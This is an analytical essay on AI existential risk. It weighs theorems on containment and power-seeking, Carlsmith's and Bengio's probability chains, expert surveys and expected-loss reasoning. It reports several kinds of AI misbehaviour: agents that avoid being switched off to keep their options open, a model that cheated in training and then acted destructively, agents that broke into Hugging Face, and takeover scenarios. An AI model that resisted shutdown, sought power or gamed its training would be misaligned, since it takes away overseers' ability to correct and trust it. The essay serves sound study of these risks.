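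Some people have tried to replace such estimates with mathematical proof. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, base theirs on a result by Alan Turing. Some computer programs eventually stop, while others run forever. Determining which will happen for a given program and input is called the halting problem, and Turing showed that no program can solve it correctly in every case.

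The proof about superintelligence works by contradiction.

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and doesn't if T runs forever.
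4. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as input, and conclude that containing it is impossible too.

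The proof is correct, but it applies to a checker that has to be right about every possible program. Some individual programs can still be checked. A program that prints "hello" and stops is plainly harmless, and engineers already prove that some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, behave as they should. A checker could also answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and people could run only the programs it correctly marked safe. The halting problem doesn't rule this out, but people would have to give up some harmless programs that the checker couldn't decide about. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, since they count a superintelligence as containable only if the control stops it when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise.

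On restricted programs, they reply that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would need to be far more flexible than a train scheduler, and that existing methods of proof couldn't handle it. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues themselves give the best reason not to read too much into the result. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without worrying about it. The researchers doubt that this practical kind of safety would extend to superintelligence, but they admit that computability theory can't settle the matter. The theorem rules out one sort of guarantee, but it would be just as true if every AI ever built were harmless, so it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

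### Theorems about power

Another group of theorems concerns what AIs would want, so it bears more directly on the book's second premise. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines mathematically whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their final goals were. It models the world as a finite set of states, and the agent moves between them by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a value for the agent. An optimal agent chooses the actions that earn it the most reward over time.

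They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

power of s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V − R)

V is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and R is the reward for s itself, which the definition subtracts because the agent can't control where it starts. γ, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards relative to earlier ones. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

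For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever. That state is worth 1/2 on average, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and then stay there will pick the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. Power increases with the number of options, and is 9/10 when there are nine states to choose from.

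Suppose an agent that cares only about the long run has to choose between being switched off and going through a door that leads to nine other permanent states. Its best option is to reach whichever of the ten states has the highest reward. With random rewards, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the agent should avoid the off switch in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues prove similar results for a wide range of environments in which somebody can shut down or destroy the agent. These results don't require the agent to have a survival instinct or any other human trait.

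The proof assumes perfectly optimal agents, which real AIs aren't, and Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the theory to systems that learn. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly extends the theory by replacing optimality with a weaker condition, roughly that changing a decision-making process's settings can direct it toward many different outcomes. Many imperfect decision-makers meet that condition.

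A larger problem is that a result about "most reward functions" may not apply to the AI that a company trains. The theorems count possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. If training made the tenth goal much more likely than the other nine, the agent would usually let people switch it off, even though the theorem would still be true. "Power" here also means having options, which is weaker than its ordinary meaning, and an agent can keep its options open without taking anything from anyone. The model has a single decision-maker, so it doesn't include other people who might lose a struggle, bargain or fight back.

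Two philosophers have raised this kind of objection. J. Dmitri Gallow found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more options later. He didn't find a general tendency to acquire resources, and he thinks the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. David Thorstad argues that the leading power-seeking theorems don't show that AI is likely to disempower humanity.

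The theorems are still useful because they explain why an AI with an arbitrary goal might resist being switched off, which answers people who think that only a machine with human instincts would do so. But the conclusion that everyone dies depends on three further claims that the theorems don't address: that training will produce such a goal, that the AI will pursue it without restraint, and that killing people will be the best way to keep its options open.

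### How sure the book wants its readers to be

Harms thinks critics who call the book overconfident have misread it. He says its thesis is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. The authors' pessimism comes from many years of searching for solutions without finding any, and a short book for the general public can't pass on that experience. Harms says a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as the authors is probably making a mistake.

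Yudkowsky and Soares say that catastrophe is as easy to predict as ice melting in hot water, which suggests they are nearly certain of it. A plain prediction alone wouldn't show this, since a forecaster who says "it will rain tomorrow" hasn't claimed to be 99% sure. Alexander, who puts the probability of catastrophe below 25%, guesses that MIRI's estimate is around 95% to 99%. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

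Harms also concedes a lot with this defence. If the strongest grounds for near-certainty are years of private effort, other people can't examine them as they could an argument. A small group might easily fail for two decades to solve a problem that much larger groups solve later, particularly since the systems it was worrying about didn't exist for most of that time. Its failure is much stronger evidence that the problem is difficult than that nobody will solve it in time.

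### Amodei's objection

Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He has an interest in rejecting it, because his company builds the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

Amodei disputes the argument that an AI trained on a huge variety of tasks will learn to seek power everywhere because gaining power helps with nearly all of them. He thinks this argument rests on a hidden assumption that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that a model picks up many human-like characters from the text it learns from, and that later training seems to select among them more than it installs a new goal. Amodei adds that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often a neat story about training turns out to be wrong.

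One of his own examples shows how odd the results can be. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat and then trained it in environments where it could cheat. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it must be a bad person, and started behaving destructively in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the environments. Claude could then cheat without concluding that it was bad.

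This case counts against the idea that training steadily pushes every AI towards seizing power, since changing the instructions removed the problem. But hardly anyone would have predicted the problem or the fix, and developers who can't predict what training does to a weak model have little basis for confidence about a strong one.

Amodei defends a more moderate position than the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. His argument for worry doesn't require knowing how an AI will go wrong. Models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some of the persistent ones will be destructive, first on a small scale and later perhaps on a scale that threatens humanity. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video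 game in which it has to defeat everyone else.

In this version of the argument, catastrophe is still a danger but no longer inevitable, and nothing determines whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. Amodei says misalignment has "a measurable probability of happening", but nobody has yet found a way to measure that probability.

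## How probabilities of catastrophe are reached and what they are worth

Many people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but nobody has measured it. Some divide the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities. Others ask a group of people for a number and report the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. Well-informed people have used both methods, and their estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

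### Bengio's four statements

Bengio's FAQ includes a poll in which he invites everyone to estimate the probability of each of four statements, assuming society makes no relevant change to its structure or regulations.

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
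- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D:** If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

If P_A, P_B, P_C and P_D are the four probabilities, then

risk = P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. The chance that B doesn't happen is 1 − P_B and the chance that C doesn't is 1 − P_C, so their product is the chance that neither happens. The last part is the chance that the defences fail.

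| | P_A | P_B | P_C | P_D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly hopeful person | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7% |
| A fairly worried person | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 47% |

The hopeful person's risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) × 0.3 = 0.066. Neither person's opinion of any single statement is outlandish, but the worried person's risk is seven times as high.

The formula treats B and C as independent, but they may not be, because carelessness that leads to one would probably lead to the other. With the hopeful person's numbers, the chance of at least one is 30% if B happens only when C does, and 50% if they never happen together. The risk is then between 4.5% and 7.5%, so the independence assumption matters much less than the four estimates do.

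Bengio adds that someone who is unsure of the probabilities should average the risk over their possible values. Averaging each probability first and then applying the formula can give a different result. Suppose the hopeful and the worried person are equally likely to be right. The average of their two risks is 27%, but averaging their answers to each question gives 0.7, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5, and the formula then gives only 21%. The second figure is too low because the same person gives the more worrying answer to every question.

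Bengio's result isn't quite a P(doom) either, because his 2023 poll covers the ten years to 2033 and he counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic. A person could consistently give a high probability of catastrophe in the poll and a low one for human extinction.

### Six premises and five ways out

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021 while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their situation well enough to seek power. He assigned a probability to each of six premises about the years up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier premises were true.

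| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
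| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest revisions can produce a change that large, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example) doubles the product.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he listed ways for people to escape. He gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he sees a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If it doesn't, he gives better methods a 70% chance of solving the problem. If they fail too, he sees a 60% chance that a frightening near miss persuades people to shut the AI down, and finally a 20% chance that the AI simply can't defeat humanity. Catastrophe happens only if every escape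 fails:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

His 2.6% covers only misaligned AI that kills or disempowers everyone. He puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way at perhaps 8%, so quoting 2.6% as his overall estimate greatly understates his concern. He finds even a one-in-forty chance appalling and compares it to being driven around by a ten-year-old.

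He disagrees sharply with Yudkowsky and Soares about training. He thinks developers can reward an AI for good behaviour and punish it for bad behaviour in so many situations that it will probably end up friendly. If we cut both of his 70% figures to 10% and keep his other figures, the result rises to 23%. That is still far from near-certainty, mainly because he also thinks a near miss would probably lead people to shut the AI down.

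### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive. They point out that anyone who expects survival is also relying on a story, which may be just as speculative as the stories of destruction that people usually attack on those grounds. They think there are four main survival stories.

| Story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
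|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody works out how to build an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity | Progress has been fast, and millions of merely human-level AIs might be enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Companies and countries are racing, and each gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AIs have no wish to destroy people | AIs and people may compete for resources and control |
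| Oversight | People detect and disable the AIs that do | The safeguards would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time |

The alignment story covers any AI whose goals would leave humanity alive, even one that cared only about obscure mathematics or flew off into space. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that companies would have no use for such an AI and would keep building others until one stayed and pursued goals on Earth.

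They also doubt that good oversight would last. Researchers who had a perfectly safe system would be tempted to make it more powerful, and the old safeguards might not work on the new version. Even if safeguards were usually adequate, there could be periods when they weren't, and one such period could be enough for a catastrophe.

To get a probability, the philosophers estimate the chance that each story fails, given that the ones before it have failed, and multiply the four. Someone who gives each story an even chance gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Someone who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%, and someone who gives each 10% gets 66%. A person who thinks each story has between a 5% and a 25% chance should put the risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

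Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If a technical or cultural plateau has an 80% chance of saving us, the total risk is below 5% only if alignment and oversight together have more than a 75% chance of working when there is no plateau, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Anyone who says the risk is far below 5% should explain which of these they think is so likely to save us, and why.

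This is a useful demand, but two of the paper's choices raise its figures. It covers the next few thousand years, over which small risks can accumulate, and it counts a lasting loss of human autonomy as destruction. The list of stories may also be incomplete. If a fifth way to survive had an even chance of working when the others failed, every total would halve. Cappelen and colleagues mention this possibility but don't do the calculation.

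### Where the argument is weakest

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, looks for steps in the standard argument that its supporters haven't established. She divides the argument into three claims: superhuman AIs will pursue goals, those goals will be terrible for people, and the AIs will be powerful enough to get their way.

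On the first claim, she points out that pursuing a goal comes in degrees. She imagines a robot that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would never try to take over a factory to make more cleaning robots. Companies might prefer systems like this, because an AI that pursued its goal by any means would cause its owner trouble long before it threatened humanity.

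This objection has weakened since 2022. Grace described a possible future in which people mostly wanted systems that turned inputs into outputs, as GPT did, and could easily build them without goals of their own. Companies have since put tens of thousands of agents to work, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal nobody had intended.

Grace has a better case on the second claim. People's values differ, and most of us could live in a world run according to someone else's, so an AI's values would only need to be close enough, not perfect. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single thing out of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that people make this sort of mistake when they write a list from memory, but programs that learn faces from examples almost never leave out the nose.

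However, nobody can see an AI's values the way anyone can see a missing nose. Grace accepts that training might produce an AI that only pretends to share our values, and that its real values could then be almost anything. Her comparison is reassuring only if developers can avoid producing such an AI.

An AI with bad goals might also have no use for world domination. A player who cares only about winning the current chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to play better chess in ten years. Grace says that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that it isn't worth considering. A takeover might be much easier for an AI, but nobody has measured how much easier, so we don't know whether it would be the best plan for a typical goal.

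On the third claim, she doubts that being smarter than any individual would be enough. Building the first atomic bombs took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

Finally, Grace repeats the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that aren't quite ours, can do things no individual can, and seek power. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. One can reasonably reply that a corporation consists of people, who can refuse to help it kill everyone, and that it can't copy itself overnight. But these differences then become part of the argument that AI is dangerous, and anyone estimating the risk has to judge how much they matter.

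She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. The steps most open to doubt are that training will give AIs goals that are very bad and very far-reaching, and that a takeover will be a practical way to achieve them. Carlsmith was also least sure about how hard it is to prevent unwanted power-seeking and whether that power-seeking would cause humans to lose all their power.

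### Long chains and missing branches

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied the probabilities. Trump won. Yudkowsky uses this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

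If someone considers each step in a chain 80% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 51% for three steps, 26% for six and 11% for ten. The number of steps depends partly on who writes the list, and splitting one step into two doesn't change the actual risk.

Multiplying is correct if each probability is right, so the fallacy is in how people choose the probabilities. They tend to avoid figures such as 98%, even for steps that deserve them. They also forget to update the probability of a later step on the success of the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages, for example, is the favourite, so his chance at the sixth should be much better than even. And they may list only one route to an event that could happen in several ways.

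The 2.6% estimate may have the second problem. Bentham's Bulldog gives researchers a 70% chance of solving alignment if ordinary training fails to produce it. But that failure would show that alignment is harder than he expected. If the researchers' chance is then only 30%, the estimate rises from 2.6% to 6%. A similar doubt applies to each later step, because if both attempts had failed, the developers were probably not particularly careful.

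It is just as easy to overestimate the probability of catastrophe. A list of steps to disaster may leave out a chance to recover, and a list of survival stories may be incomplete. People can also multiply the steps needed for survival instead of those needed for disaster. Suppose survival requires developers to recognise the danger in time, find a solution, all adopt it, and keep using it. If each of these is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of survival is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the chance of doom is 59%. No single step sounds hopeless, but multiplying them makes survival look unlikely, as it did with Trump's nomination.

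One way to check a result is to describe the same event with a short chain and a long one. If the answers differ greatly, at least one set of probabilities is wrong, though the check can't show which.

People also disagree about how to handle a range of estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest about the future of AI, Bates gave a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk. He argued that averages mislead when people's estimates for each step differ by orders of magnitude, and that the risk in our world is more likely than not below 3%. A commenter on the forum copy, *Dissolving AI Risk*, questioned his use of geometric means, which are calculated by multiplying the numbers and taking a root instead of adding and dividing.

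The choice of averaging method greatly affects the result. Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%. The ordinary average is 25.5%, and the geometric mean is 7%. The geometric mean of the odds, which the commenter would have expected, corresponds to a probability of 9%. If one of the experts is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the chance of catastrophe is 25.5%. Bates may be right that most plausible worlds are fairly safe, but people don't know which world they are in, and the dangerous ones contribute most of the risk.

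### Asking people for a number

The 2022 forecasting tournament is still one of the most thorough attempts to collect people's probability estimates, with participants spending months trying to persuade each other. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Only a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. Few people in either group changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

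In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate was a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Good outcomes from advanced AI seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of the researchers, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

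Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, so only about one in seven answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the doomer's point of view. If others declined for the same reason, the median is too high. But people who found the subject frightening might have declined too, and nobody knows how the rest would have answered.

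Answers in the same survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents expected an even chance by 2047 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 of machines that could fully take over every occupation. Those are nearly the same event, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Respondents probably don't have a precise opinion about whether AI will kill them either.

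*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers that 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave before a conference in February 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
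| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

This table shouldn't be read as a rising trend, because the surveys asked different groups different questions. A commenter on the 2026 survey pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms, and doubt that human-level AI is close, rarely go to a "summit on existential security". Likewise, someone who joins a campaign against flooding probably thinks floods are likely, whether or not they are right.

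We also can't simply prefer the superforecasters for their record, because they badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. That error counts against their 0.38% estimate for extinction to the extent that they expected powerful AI to arrive late, but it doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

Surveys of researchers' greatest worries measure priorities, so their results can't be turned into probabilities and don't necessarily contradict the estimates above. In RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all ranked higher. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already here.

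For *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked national-security professionals how the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe compared with the risk they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The respondents included former under-secretaries and retired senior officers, and the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* gives their number as 111. A majority put the risk at or above their limit. Two respondents could give the same answer while one thought the risk was 1% and the other 20%, if their limits differed. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey.

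### Why the experts disagree

The most extreme individual estimates are further apart than any of these medians. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts it below 1%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI to find out where such differences come from. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements but did not ask for their P(doom).

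The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a tool they can control. They tend to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second see future AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

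Field found that the least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with many different goals would all seek things such as power and self-preservation. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the term well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

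Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be partly true, but the evidence is weak. People who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was also only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

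Field also ran an experiment relevant to his suggestion, in which he gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and he couldn't tell the effects of the texts apart. Reading one short text is not the same as studying a subject, so the result doesn't refute his suggestion. But months of argument in the tournament also changed few minds, and the experiment suggests that most of the disagreement isn't about facts that one side could look up.

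The sample was also small. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme he belonged to.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are so unreliable that governments should ignore them. They say we should ask for evidence, just as we would if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. A government has to be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and some experts' feeling that the risk is 10% isn't a justification.

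They consider three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. One is to use past cases, as insurers do. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might shift by 20% depending on which other drivers it looks at, but the estimate is still good enough for business. Extinction by AI has no past cases, and the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, give no information about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line drawn through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems that people fear.

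Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit because they have seen thousands of small impacts and have a theory of how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves the forecaster's own record, and Narayanan and Kapoor show why it is a poor test of how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and one reports it exactly while the other never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and their average scores differ by something of the order of 0.0001 under a common scoring rule. Chance makes individual scores vary by about 0.3, so detecting the difference takes around 100 million forecasts. The second forecaster could therefore overstate one-in-a-million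 risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

The proof is sound, but it applies to the low end of the disputed probabilities. A forecaster's track record couldn't show whether someone who says 1% should have said 0.0001%, but it could expose someone who habitually says 30% when the truth is 3%, because after 100 such forecasts about 3 events would have happened instead of 30. However, skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and forecasting more elections can't settle whether it does.

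Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict AI.

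The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor comes from a reader who commented under their essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would be unnecessary or that it would probably increase the risk, yet they claim both. They also use rough numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a figure near 0.015%.

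Defenders of forecasting add that words are no better than numbers. When an intelligence researcher asked 23 NATO officers to convert phrases such as "probable" into percentages, their answers varied widely. Numbers also let people record how their opinion changes. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators still denied it would happen. But that question covered only a few months, forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from, and events soon settled it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind.

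A government shouldn't treat 3% and 6% as different findings, but that doesn't mean it should act as if it had no information. An official who hears "25%" can ask which steps the figure depends on, and may learn that most of it comes from a belief that training can't produce safe goals. That belief can be debated and, to some extent, tested by experiment.

Very low and very high estimates need extra care because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. Suppose an optimist calculates a risk of 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake and the risk is really 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, fifty times the calculated figure. Allowing for mistakes in the same way would lower an estimate of 99%.

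### Probabilities that depend on choices

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the "probability of doom" badly misleading because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. Their choices could make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He became frustrated at repeatedly hearing people at AI companies talk fatalistically about their P(doom), though their own decisions could change it.

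This is a good reason for the head of an AI company not to treat the figure as fixed. Most other people don't control what the companies do, so for them it is something to predict. A probability can also take choices into account if the question states them. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the chance of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than an overall figure.

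Bengio's formula assumes that society carries on without new rules. He says that if a thousand times fewer people had access to such an AI, the risk would fall by almost as much. With the hopeful person's numbers, if everyone with access is equally likely to misuse the AI and they act independently, the chance that B or C happens falls from 44% to about 0.06%. The total risk falls from 6.6% to about 0.009%, or roughly 760 times lower. Real restrictions would reduce the risk less, because dangerous people would try harder than others to get round them. But two people who agreed on all of Bengio's probabilities could still give very different answers to "what is your P(doom)?" if only one of them expected governments to restrict access.

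A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that anyone can define the risk without such measures. An asteroid's path is the same whether or not people prepare for it, so astronomers can say what would happen if nobody did anything. But AI companies always do some safety work, because customers want products that do what they're told, and there is no clear line between that work and extra precautions. Someone who gives a conditional estimate should therefore describe the policy it assumes in some detail. Bengio describes his only loosely, as "no structural and relevant regulatory change".

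Nielsen also explains why better arguments may not make people's estimates converge. The most convincing case that extinction could happen would be a detailed recipe for causing it, which nobody should publish. If people can describe a route in full, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so it can't show what a superintelligence might add. And a convincing warning would probably make people act to prevent the disaster. If physicists had shown in the early 1940s that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one. So if humanity survives superintelligence, nobody will be able to tell from that whether a person who said 50% in 2026 was mistaken, or was right and helped to change the outcome.

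## What a probable but uncertain catastrophe justifies doing

People have to decide what to do about superintelligence before anyone can tell which estimates of the risk were right. Governments made a similar decision in September 1987, when they signed the Montreal Protocol to limit gases that damage the ozone layer. Scientists hadn't yet settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Manufacturers expected to find substitutes, so the treaty was fairly cheap. Restricting AI could cost far more, which makes it more important to know how large the risk is and how much a restriction would lower it.

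### Expected loss

The usual way to compare uncertain disasters is by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that all of them die is an expected loss of

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths

If superintelligence had a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected death toll would be about 80 million, roughly that of the Second World War. This figure is an average rather than a prediction, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does.

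The expected loss describes the size of the problem, but the value of a remedy depends on how much it lowers the risk. An action is worth taking if

(risk without it − risk with it) × loss > cost of the action

A treaty would save lives only to the extent that it lowered the risk. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average, as many as cutting it from 1% to zero.

Delaying superintelligence means giving up any benefits it would have brought in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, and AI might find ways to prevent some of those deaths. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of them from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million more deaths, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 60 million / 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence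 would prevent a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough. The required reduction is even smaller if we also count the future people who would never be born because of extinction.

Expected loss also treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 1% of humanity. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild. A government that delays superintelligence can also change its mind next year, whereas one that wrongly allows it may be unable to correct the mistake. This is a reason to accept some losses from waiting, though some of those would also be irreversible, such as deaths from diseases that AI would have cured.

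### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because they would gain infinite happiness if right and lose little if wrong. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so the argument works just as well if the chance is one in a trillion. Some critics think warnings about superintelligence have the same fault, because the stakes are so vast that nobody has to show the probability is worth considering.

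Very small probabilities also make it hard to know which way to act. One person might claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that superintelligence will destroy humanity, and another might claim the same chance that only a superintelligence can save humanity from some other danger. Nobody could tell which claim was more likely to be true.

Bengio replies that the probabilities aren't tiny. He points to the median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and says such figures "are not Pascal's wager territory". He adds that the losses needn't be infinite, because AI could do unacceptable harm well short of extinction.

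If the loss is finite, a far-fetched story no longer wins automatically. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 0.008 deaths, which would justify almost no expense. (The problem returns for anyone who also counts all the people who might live in the future. If there would be 10¹⁶ of them, the same tiny chance costs 10,000 lives on average.)

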